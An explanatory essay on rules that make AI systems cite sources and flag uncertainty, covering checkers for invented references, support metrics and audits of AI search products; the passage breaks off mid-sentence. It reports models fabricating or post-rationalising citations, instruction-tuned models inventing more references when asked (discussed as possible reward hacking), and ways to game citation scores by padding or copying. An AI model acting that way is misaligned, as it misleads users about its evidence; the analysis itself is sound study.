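# Source citation and uncertainty flags as rules for AI output: what can be enforced and what is only labelled

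## What rules about sources and uncertainty ask of an AI system

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries in search engines, write fluent answers that are sometimes false. Regulators, courts and developers often respond by asking that these systems name their sources and flag uncertainty. Scholars have long done both, using footnotes to let readers check a statement and words like "probably" to warn that it may not hold. But a scholar who cites an article has usually opened it, and one who writes "probably" usually has a doubt in mind. Nobody can assume either of a language model, so a rule on sources or uncertainty has to state exactly what it requires.

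Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe alongside lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and gets this answer:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (source A). It probably also makes lisinopril less effective (source B).

A *citation* points from one statement to a page, paper or passage, for example through a link to a patient leaflet or a journal article. A link to a journal article is a *fabricated citation* if no journal ever published the article, or if the model made up its title, authors or identifier. A *hedge*, such as "probably", expresses doubt about one particular statement. A *blanket disclaimer*, such as a notice under the chat window that AI makes mistakes, appears with the same wording under every answer, doubtful or not. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, promised the Italian Competition Authority (2026) a banner of this kind. Mondaq's *Transparency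 of information and generative artificial intelligence* quotes part of it: "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies".

The form of a citation limits what anyone can check. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of research on text that comes with evidence, distinguishes between markers placed directly after a statement, a separate list of references, and verbatim quotation. It also distinguishes citations to whole documents from citations to a paragraph or a sentence. A rule that only requires a system to name its sources specifies none of this. A list at the foot of the page or a link to a 300-page report would satisfy it, though neither would be much use to the patient.

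### How a citation gets into an answer

A model can cite from memory, without looking anything up. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at continuing text. The model then produces a title or a web address the way it produces any other text. The reference may be real, because it appeared often enough in the training data, or it may only resemble real ones. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) mentions the familiar case of early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search component and commonly produced broken links and invented titles.

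Most systems that researchers study search before they write. The system looks for passages relevant to the user's question and adds the best ones to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieval alone yields no citations, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, so the developer must also get the model to mark which passage goes with which statement. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generation-time citation" when the model writes these markers in the same pass as the answer. The model chooses each marker based on the text it has already written and the evidence the search returned. In some variants, the user pastes in the documents, or the model can decide mid-answer to search again.

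In the remaining approach, called post-hoc citation, the model drafts the whole answer without sources, and a separate step then looks for a document that fits each statement and attaches it. This step has a complete text to work on, and the approach may suit a reader who mainly wants somewhere to check each statement. But the sources play no part in the writing. Some systems combine retrieval with post-hoc citation. They retrieve passages, write an answer from them without citations, and then run a new search for sources to cite, so the cited documents may differ from the ones used to write the answer. Wallat and colleagues regard any citation from such a separate step as unfaithful by design, meaning that it cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

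The patient cannot tell which of these happened. The two sentences about ibuprofen could come out word for word the same by every route.

### Four questions about a citation

*Does the source exist?* This is the plainest of the four, and an outsider can try to answer it by looking the source up.

A citation supports a statement if the source, read on its own, backs it up. The leaflet might discuss ibuprofen and stomach bleeding without mentioning blood pressure, in which case citation A points to a real source that doesn't support the statement. A source can also support a false statement, for example if the leaflet is out of date. Over many answers, researchers report citation recall (the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support the statement they accompany). They often use a *judge model*, a language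 model that decides in place of a person whether a source supports a statement.

*Does the citation suit the question?* Wallat and colleagues give the case of a user who asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer, "three months", has no citation. The citations are attached instead to the word "novel" and to the book's title, which the user had already typed. Every one of them might pass a support check and raise the system's average score, even though the one fact the user wanted has no citation. In the drug answer, the equivalent would be a link showing that lisinopril is a blood pressure drug.

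A model *uses* a source when it relies on that source to produce a statement. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from training alone, then find a retrieved page that agrees and cite it. The page supports the claim, but the model did not use it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and a citation added this way is a *post-rationalised citation*. Such a citation can also fail to support the claim, as when the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes support from use with two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" It argues that the second cannot be answered from the output, because a model may produce identical text whether it read the fact in the document or recalled it.

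Whether it matters that a model used the source it cites depends on what the citation is for. A patient who opens the leaflet and finds the sentence there has what they need, however the model produced its answer. Historians, too, sometimes remember a date and find the reference afterwards, and readers do not mind. The case for caring rests on people who will not or cannot check. They take a citation to a dense pharmacology paper as a sign that the answer came from that paper, and they trust the answer more as a result. Wallat and colleagues make this argument for law and medicine, where the documents are complex and misplaced trust is harmful. The argument seems good in those fields but weak for simple facts such as the capital of Germany.

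A cited document can support a statement even if the model didn't use it, and a model can use a document but misread it, so that the document doesn't support the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, but they note that earlier work applied "faithfulness" to support alone. If a rule required "faithful citations" without defining the term, two competent testers could therefore measure different things.

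### Two questions about doubt

The hedge in the example can also be checked in more than one way. One check is *calibration*, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Of all the answers a system gives at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers, which complicates enforcement because a complaint about one answer cannot prove bad calibration. If ibuprofen turned out to have no effect on lisinopril, the word "probably" would still not have been a mistake, because some of the things a careful writer calls probable are false. Proving bad calibration takes a collection of answers known to be true or false and, for words instead of percentages, some agreement on what number "probably" stands for.

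Another test is whether the hedge matches the model's own confidence. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question many times and checking how consistent its answers are. If the model answers 12 times out of 20 that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril and 8 times that it has no effect, "probably" is about right and a flat assertion overstates the model's confidence. A hedge whose strength matches the model's confidence is called *faithful hedging*.

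An AI system's wording can match its own confidence without matching how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose a model learned a wrong dose in training and repeats it 20 times out of 20. If it states the dose without qualification, the wording reflects the model's confidence, but the patient still gets a confident error. Adding "possibly" would serve the reader better but misreport the model's confidence. A rule that says "the system shall indicate when it is unsure" could require either kind of match, so the drafter has to specify which.

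### Presence, process and outcome

Rules on sources and doubt come in three kinds. A *presence rule* requires something to be shown. New York nearly enacted a very pure one. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a notice, clearly and conspicuously on the user interface, that outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty would have been up to $1,000 for each user who saw no notice, so a service with a million such users would have faced up to $1 billion. The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that November. Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports her objection that the bill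 was "one-size-fits-all" and would have covered artistic and expressive content not meant as fact.

A *process rule* is a duty to take certain steps and describe them. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" towards clear and accurate attribution in its AI search features. Google must also publish an account of those steps and of how it ensures and measures factuality. A company can comply with such a rule and still show some bad citations.

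An *outcome rule* is a duty to reach a measured result. For example, a rule might require that at least 95% of citations in a random sample of 1,000 answers support the statements they accompany. Real texts tend to set a goal without a number. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which governs the language models that US agencies buy, says that models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement applies to the answers themselves, whatever steps the developer took, but it sets no rate or test. It also depends on the state of the evidence. A model can give the same answer 20 times out of 20 about a drug on which the evidence is contradictory, so a check of the model's own confidence would miss such cases.

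### What makes a rule enforceable

For a regulator or a court, a rule is enforceable when someone outside the company can establish a breach and the breach has consequences. The New York bill met nearly all of these requirements. Any user could see whether the notice was there, and two inspectors would seldom disagree about whether a company had complied, except perhaps over the word "conspicuously". In a borderline case from Campbell's report, Grok, the chatbot on X, carried its warning in the terms of service and not on the screen where users type. Each user without a notice counted as one violation, and the bill specified who was responsible and what they would pay.

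An outsider can observe what is needed to check the rule "citations must support the statements they accompany" if the sources are open to them, but testers are harder to bring into agreement on what counts as support. One tester will accept an article on anti-inflammatory drugs in general as support for a sentence on ibuprofen, and another will want ibuprofen by name. The rule also needs a threshold, because no system that writes millions of answers will have zero failures, and the threshold is useful only if the tester's error rates are known. Suppose the law requires 95% and a system's true rate is 97%. A strict tester who wrongly rejects 4% of good citations and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones will record about 93.7%, so a compliant company fails. A lax tester who rejects 1% of good citations and accepts 60% of bad ones will record 95.1% for a system whose true rate is 90%, so that company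 passes. Without those error rates, a court cannot tell the two situations apart.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. If a citation is wrong, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the search index that returned a poor passage, or the pharmacy whose website runs the chatbot. The New York drafters listed owner, licensee and operator together. That works for a banner, which any of them could put up, but less well for a defect that only one of them can repair. Even when a failure is measured well, the rule isn't enforced unless a penalty follows.

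A duty to cite only sources that the model used comes first in this list because the answer alone does not show whether the model used them. To check, an inspector would need to run experiments on the system or see inside the model, and the rule would have to grant that access.

### Performative labels

The requirements that are easiest to enforce are also the easiest to satisfy without informing the reader. A *performative label* is a citation or warning that satisfies a rule but gives the reader no information about the answer it accompanies. One test is whether the label would have been different had the answer been wrong. A blanket disclaimer appears with probability 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule a reader who sees it should not change their estimate that the answer is correct. A newcomer may learn from it that the system makes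 errors in general, which is useful, but it does not help a patient decide whether to trust a particular sentence about lisinopril.

The New York bill arose from a case like this. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kirsten Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors. The bill would have put the same notice beside those allegations as beside every true sentence the system wrote about the legislature.

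Hedges and citations can become mere labels. A developer required to make a model "express uncertainty" can have it write "probably" before every claim. A developer required to show sources can attach a link to the word "lisinopril" and leave the claim about a drug interaction uncited.

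## Checking that a cited source exists

Checks on whether a cited source exists often go wrong, mostly by labelling real works as fabricated. Anyone who attaches a penalty to a failed check has to plan for these errors.

### The procedure

The checker starts by extracting the references from the text. Web links are easy to find, but bibliography entries are harder because every journal has its own format and PDFs add scanning errors and stray hyphens. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, built a checker that splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue with a standard parser. If no database returns a match, a language model reads the reference again. A mistake at this stage makes a real source look fabricated, since a search for a garbled title finds nothing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from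 scientific papers. They inspected the ones that matched nothing and found that the usual causes were badly parsed titles and non-academic sources.

The next step is to check identifiers such as the DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. Looking up a DOI to see whether it leads to a record takes little effort but catches few bad references. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 references for comparing citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that a DOI lookup alone caught 21.8% of the bad references. More than half of the valid ones had no DOI. A working identifier can also belong to a different paper, so the checker has to compare the record with the reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study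 with the database number of an orthodontics paper.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks web links by requesting each page. If the request fails, the paper looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A saved copy means the page once existed and the link is merely dead. If there is no copy, the paper counts the link as hallucinated, although the archive may never have saved the page.

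Many failed requests don't show whether a source exists. Academic publishers often block automated visitors, and in one test by Rao and colleagues they blocked between 6.6% and 17.0% of links, depending on the model. The researchers did not count these as failures, and a check with a real browser found 99.7% of such links live. Paywalls and timeouts leave more links undecided. Of 600 undecided links that the researchers opened in a browser, 89% led to a page that was live or blocked only to automated visitors, so calling them all fabricated would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

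For books and papers, the checker searches databases by title and scores how closely the best result matches. Xu and colleagues accept a match above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. Only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those generated by language models. Topaz and colleagues use the same threshold and search four databases (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) because each has gaps. A person reviews every candidate match.

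Databases can also list works that do not exist. Xu and colleagues found a 2018 article on hardware security that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite it. The journal's own archive has no such article. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference when Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so this one would probably pass, as would other fabricated references that enough authors have copied.

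A person has to check the references that software can't confirm. Xu and colleagues ran their checker over 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking those. The team went through the complete proceedings of one 2021 conference to confirm that a supposed paper called "Heimdallr" was not there. Of the flagged references, 51.4% were real works, 19.4% were websites, code repositories and similar sources, and 29.2% (739) were invalid.

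Results are similar for references written by models. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) took 100 titles generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had matched nothing in a large database, and had another model search the web for them. The second model classified 21 as real works that the matching had missed, 51 as real works with inaccurate titles, and 28 as fabricated. These figures suggest that an unmatched title is a reason to check further but poor grounds for alleging fabrication.

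### Real works with invented details

Whether those 51 inaccurate titles count as fake citations depends on the definition. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, along with its own checker. It defines a citation as fake if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the record, with some tolerance for differences between a preprint and the published version. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so a real article with invented coauthors would pass their check but fail CiteAudit's.

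*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) examined 423 of the fake citations that CiteAudit had collected from real manuscripts and traced 252 of them each to a single identifiable work. In 185 of those 252, only the author names were wrong.

Conferences that punish fabricated references do not agree on what counts as one. Kim and colleagues compared the 2026 rules of three conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) counts a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with even a roughly similar title. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The Association for Computational Linguistics listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them. Kim and colleagues then rescored 20 checkers, counting it as a false positive when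 a checker flagged a real but misdescribed work. Sixteen of the 20 changed rank, and a different checker came first.

A wrong coauthor in a citation delays a reader by a minute, whereas nobody can read an invented article. A drafter who wants to penalise only invented articles has to say so in the rule and choose a checker that scores references the same way.

### How often models invent sources

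Models that answer from memory still invent many references to journal articles. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models without web search biomedical passages with one reference removed and asked for the missing reference in full. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests; 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Even among references with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7% had the right author list. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the rest.

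The task may have been harder than everyday use, since most of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference and perhaps no real paper obviously fit. But Xu and colleagues also found high rates when they asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for reading lists in computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for one from Tencent, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. References to recent work were the most often invalid, at 98.75% for those the models dated to 2025, compared with 27.6% for those dated to 2000. Little or no work from 2025 could have been in the models' training data.

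Unlike most articles, a legal source can stop existing. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai legal questions, found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. A checker that used only current statutes could flag a repealed section as invented, so their database holds every dated version.

Researchers who test systems that search the web mostly count links, so their rates are not directly comparable with those for articles. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems from 2025 and classed between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links as hallucinated, depending on the system. A "deep research" agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. Such agents run many searches and write a long report. OpenAI's equivalent agent had a rate of 3.5%.

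More recent figures are lower. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 prompts on newer models. In both settings, 1–2% of the cited links were hallucinated. The search engine itself had returned some of these links, so the pages presumably existed at some point, and part of the 1–2% is probably an error of the archive test. In a smaller trial, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented articles in five AI literature searches. A further search with Google's NotebookLM, which was not scored, produced one invented article with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

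But search does not guarantee real sources. Xu and colleagues found that switching it on had no consistent effect across their 13 models. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored Chinese legal research reports on whether the cited laws and cases exist, with 1 as the best score. Seven systems scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Giving one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, a tool for searching statutes raised its score from 0.90 to 0.93, but adding case search and web search as well brought it back to 0.90. A likely reason is that a model with a search tool can still cite sources it did not find by searching.

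Developers can eliminate most broken links by having models test them before finishing an answer. Rao and colleagues turned their archive test into an 83-line program and let three models run it on their own answers. The share of broken links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1% for all three models. A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

A law that made every chatbot show sources, including chatbots that answer from memory, could increase the number of invented citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open-weight models, some raw and some further trained to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the further-trained models by 47.8 percentage points more than that of the raw ones. A control that asked for a longer answer without mentioning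 citations showed that length alone did not explain the rise. The reason may be that a model trained to follow instructions supplies a reference whether or not it has a real one to give. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated. Its checker catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of real references, which sounds accurate. It catches 19 of the 20. But it also flags 49 of the 980 real ones, so 49 of its 68 flags, or 72%, are false. In general, if a share *p* of references is fabricated, and the checker catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

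*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

These error rates are close to those of a real checker. CiteAudit's checker caught 444 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real citations on the part of the CiteAudit test that comes from real manuscripts. Three quarters of its flags were correct, but only because 14% of the citations in that test were fake. Fake citations are much rarer in real papers overall. Zhao and colleagues put the share at 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. At about that rate, or 4 fabrications per 1,000 references, about 93% of the flags in the example would be false.

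The table repeats the same calculation with published error rates, assuming 20 fabrications per 1,000 references in every row. The two research teams used different test references, so small differences between their rows mean little.

| Checker | Fabrications caught | Real references wrongly flagged | False flags among all flags | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% | 51 of 70 | Tong and colleagues |
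| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 18 of 34 | Tong and colleagues |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72.4% | 47.0% | 461 of 475 | Tong and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookups | 47.6% | 5.0% | 49 of 59 | Kim and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookups | 90.6% | 15.4% | 151 of 169 | Kim and colleagues |
| Database tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 36 of 56 | Kim and colleagues |

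The last row probably overstates the database tool's performance, because Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark. Even so, nearly two thirds of the tool's flags would be false.

Giving a model access to databases can make it wrongly flag more real references. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look references up, it wrongly flagged 43.1% of the real ones, more than three times its rate without lookups. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when a record contradicts it. New papers are also harder to check. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references in the main test and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025.

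A vote among models does not settle doubtful cases either. Kim and colleagues had three models label 132 references. The majority was right on 97.5% of 80 fabrications from real incidents, but on only 32.7% of 52 real papers. The 52 real papers were included because the benchmark had earlier mislabelled them as fabricated. They are unusually hard cases, so the result does not give a general false-alarm rate. Still, three models can all be wrong about the same real paper, so a tribunal should not treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

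Zhao and colleagues avoid false accusations by estimating the total number of hallucinated citations rather than flagging individual ones. They measure what share of references had no match before ChatGPT appeared, treat that as ordinary error, and count only the later excess as hallucinated. They estimate that four large collections of papers contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. A regulator could use this method to track a whole system over time, but not to punish an author, because it doesn't identify which references are invented.

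### Who pays for an invented source

Courts were early to penalize invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), as Rao and colleagues recount, a court sanctioned a New York attorney over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts are well suited to checking that a cited source exists because case law is thoroughly indexed, opposing counsel has a strong incentive to look up the citations, and a named lawyer is responsible for the brief.

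Conferences now penalise authors on a larger scale. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) draws part of its test data from 647 submissions that ICLR 2026 rejected without review for fabricated references. ICLR ran an automated checker and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. Kim and colleagues note that the conference reported a significant false-positive rate, so the human review was essential.

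Most invented references get through where nobody checks references systematically. arXiv's moderators turn away a disproportionate number of manuscripts with hallucinated references, but they do not audit reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass moderation. Among 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

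All of these penalties fall on the person who files the document, and none on the developer of the model that invented the source. A good argument for this is that the filer chose to rely on the reference, signed the work and could have looked the source up. But the filer is often the person least able to spot a fake. Zhao and colleagues found that on arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. A developer could run a link check on every answer before anyone sees it, but sanctions against lawyers and authors give it little reason to.

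## Checking that the source supports the claim and suits the question

The patient's link to a leaflet about stomach bleeding would pass an existence check because the leaflet is real. To catch the mismatch, a tester has to decide how closely a page must match the sentence that cites it, then read the page and compare the two. The standard the tester chooses greatly affects the scores.

### What counts as support

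A widely used standard is called "attributable to identified sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* so that human raters could apply one test to chatbot answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. The standard does not assess whether a statement is true. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) apply it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* by putting "According to the cited pages" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary listener who knows the question and the rest of the answer would agree.

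A true claim can cite a source that doesn't support it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Grok model that correctly listed the layers of an image-recognition system but linked to a tutorial that mentions none of them.

Another example from Seo and colleagues is harder to judge. Someone asked whether 99% of people infected with Covid-19 really have no significant illness. GPT-5 answered that about 99.4% did not die, and cited a page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That percentage does not appear on the page, but the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply that 0.63% died and about 99.4% did not. Seo and colleagues class the citation as fabricated. That is fair for the rest of the sentence, in which the model added its own opinion that counting only deaths is too narrow. But the percentage can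 be worked out from the page with simple arithmetic, and many readers would accept it. Anyone writing a rule that penalises unsupported citations has to decide whether such arithmetic counts as support.

### Recall and precision

Suppose the chatbot gives the patient a longer answer, with six citations:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (A). It can also make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys (B, C). The risk is higher in older people (D). Paracetamol is usually a safer choice (E). A single dose rarely does harm (F).

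The closing question needs no source. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world does need one, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may be news to another. That leaves five statements. Say that A and E each support their whole sentence, B covers only the effect on lisinopril, C covers only the kidneys, and D and F are about something else. The citations then fully support three of the five statements:

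citation recall = fully supported statements / statements needing a source = 3/5 = 60%.

Precision counts citations instead of statements. Liu and colleagues define it as

citation precision = (*T*full + *T*part) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of citations and *T*full the number that support their whole statement alone. *T*part counts citations that cover part of a statement, but only if the citations together cover all of it and none does so alone. B and C qualify, because a system should not lose marks for combining two sources. Precision is therefore (2 + 2)/6, or 67%. The harmonic mean of the two scores, called citation *F*1, is 63%.

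*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates both scores in a benchmark called ALCE. It replaces the human rater with a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. For recall, ALCE checks whether a statement follows from all its cited passages joined together. For precision, it gives a citation no credit if those passages together do not fully support the statement. It also gives no credit if the cited passage does not support the statement alone and the remaining passages support it without that passage.

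The two definitions of precision agree on the answer above, but they can give different scores. Suppose the chatbot adds a seventh source, G, which repeats B's information about lisinopril. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, B, C and G all count, and precision rises to 5/7, or 71%. Under ALCE's definition, neither B nor G gets credit, because the sentence is still supported when either one is removed, and precision falls to 3/7, or 43%. A scorer that tests each citation alone against the whole sentence would accept only A and E, which is 2/7, or 29%. A contract that promised "citation precision of at least 60%" would therefore need to specify the formula.

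Published scores are hard to compare for the same reason. In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues found that nine studies had reused ALCE as a benchmark and that researchers had used only one other benchmark more than once.

### Raising the scores without informing anyone

A developer who has to reach a threshold can pad the answer. Adding five sentences like "Lisinopril is a blood pressure drug", each with a correct link, would raise recall from 60% to 80% and precision from 67% to 82%. The patient would learn nothing useful, and the claims about older people and single doses would still have no support. Deleting links D and F would be quicker. It would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% and both claims would remain in the answer. Citing every available source raises recall but lowers precision, which is a reason to report both scores, but padding raises both.

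A system can also get a high citation score by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tried a system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it, and another that returned only the first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness separately. The full copy did poorly on fluency because it read unlike a human answer, and the short copy did poorly on correctness because it left out much of what the question asked for. A rule that set only a citation threshold would have passed both.

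Liu and colleagues show that when someone asked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources and cited them accurately. Of the four systems they tested, Bing Chat had the highest citation precision and the lowest rating for usefulness. Precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the four systems, although four are too few to prove a general law.

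A developer can also generate several answers and keep the one that scores best. Gao and colleagues had a 2023 version of ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic score for citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the share of expected short answers that the text contained barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%. On the sample that human raters checked, their recall score rose by 4.6 percentage points and the automatic score by 8.6, so the raters confirmed just over half of the gain. On a set of "explain like I'm five" questions, they confirmed most of it.

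A citation threshold can favour the less informative system. On the "explain like I'm five" questions, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the reference points when it answered from memory, but only 12.0% when it wrote from retrieved passages, because irrelevant passages distracted it. Its citation recall was 15.5% from memory, with links attached afterwards, and 51.1% with retrieval. Today's models may well handle irrelevant passages better, but citation scores alone would not reveal a failure to do so.

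### Audits of commercial systems

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues ran one of the first audits of citations in AI search answers. Thirty-four paid raters judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, a measure called recall, which ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The raters nonetheless gave the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. The results are now dated, but the audit's definitions are still in use.

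In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited newer products through their public websites in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 of them debate questions and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A model split each answer into statements and filled in two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of entries in the support grid that the answer cites. If four listed pages all support a statement and the answer cites one, its thoroughness for that statement is 25%, although the reader has all the support they need.

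Six further metrics cover one-sided answers, overconfident answers, relevant statements, sources listed but never cited, statements that no listed source supports, and sources the answer needs. The last two can show when a long reference list does little to support the answer.

The paper gives a range of 40–80% for the citation accuracy of deep research agents. Its tables run from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5 in deep research mode, so the same model family did far better in one product than in another. The broad range is safer to rely on than the ranking, because some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Google's Gemini has an accuracy of 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's deep research mode has an accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements are not supported by any listed source. Its average answer had 30 statements, about seven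 of them relevant, and about six citations, three or four of them correct. If sources support only 2.5% of the relevant statements, fewer than one answer in five would contain a relevant statement with support. Nearly all the correct citations would then have to be attached to statements that do not address the question.

### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares whether cited sources exist with whether they support the claim. The team, at the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but support ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5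 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some newer models scored lower on support than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, against 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

A user who clicks a few links and glances at the headlines would therefore find almost nothing wrong, and neither would a regulator who tested only whether links work.

The team also limited how many tool calls (such as searches and page visits) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

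| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model given many sources mixes up which fact came from where. That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. A model that has read more can write more sentences that combine several sources, and this check scores each source separately. A sentence that needs two sources together to support it would count as two failures.

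Other evidence is mixed. Across the ten models that Seo and colleagues tested, the share of citations without support fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with more than twenty. Long reference lists therefore do not necessarily mean poor support. This comparison does not refute the overload explanation, because it counts citations rather than searches and mixes different models.

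There are other reasons not to lean too hard on the exact percentages:

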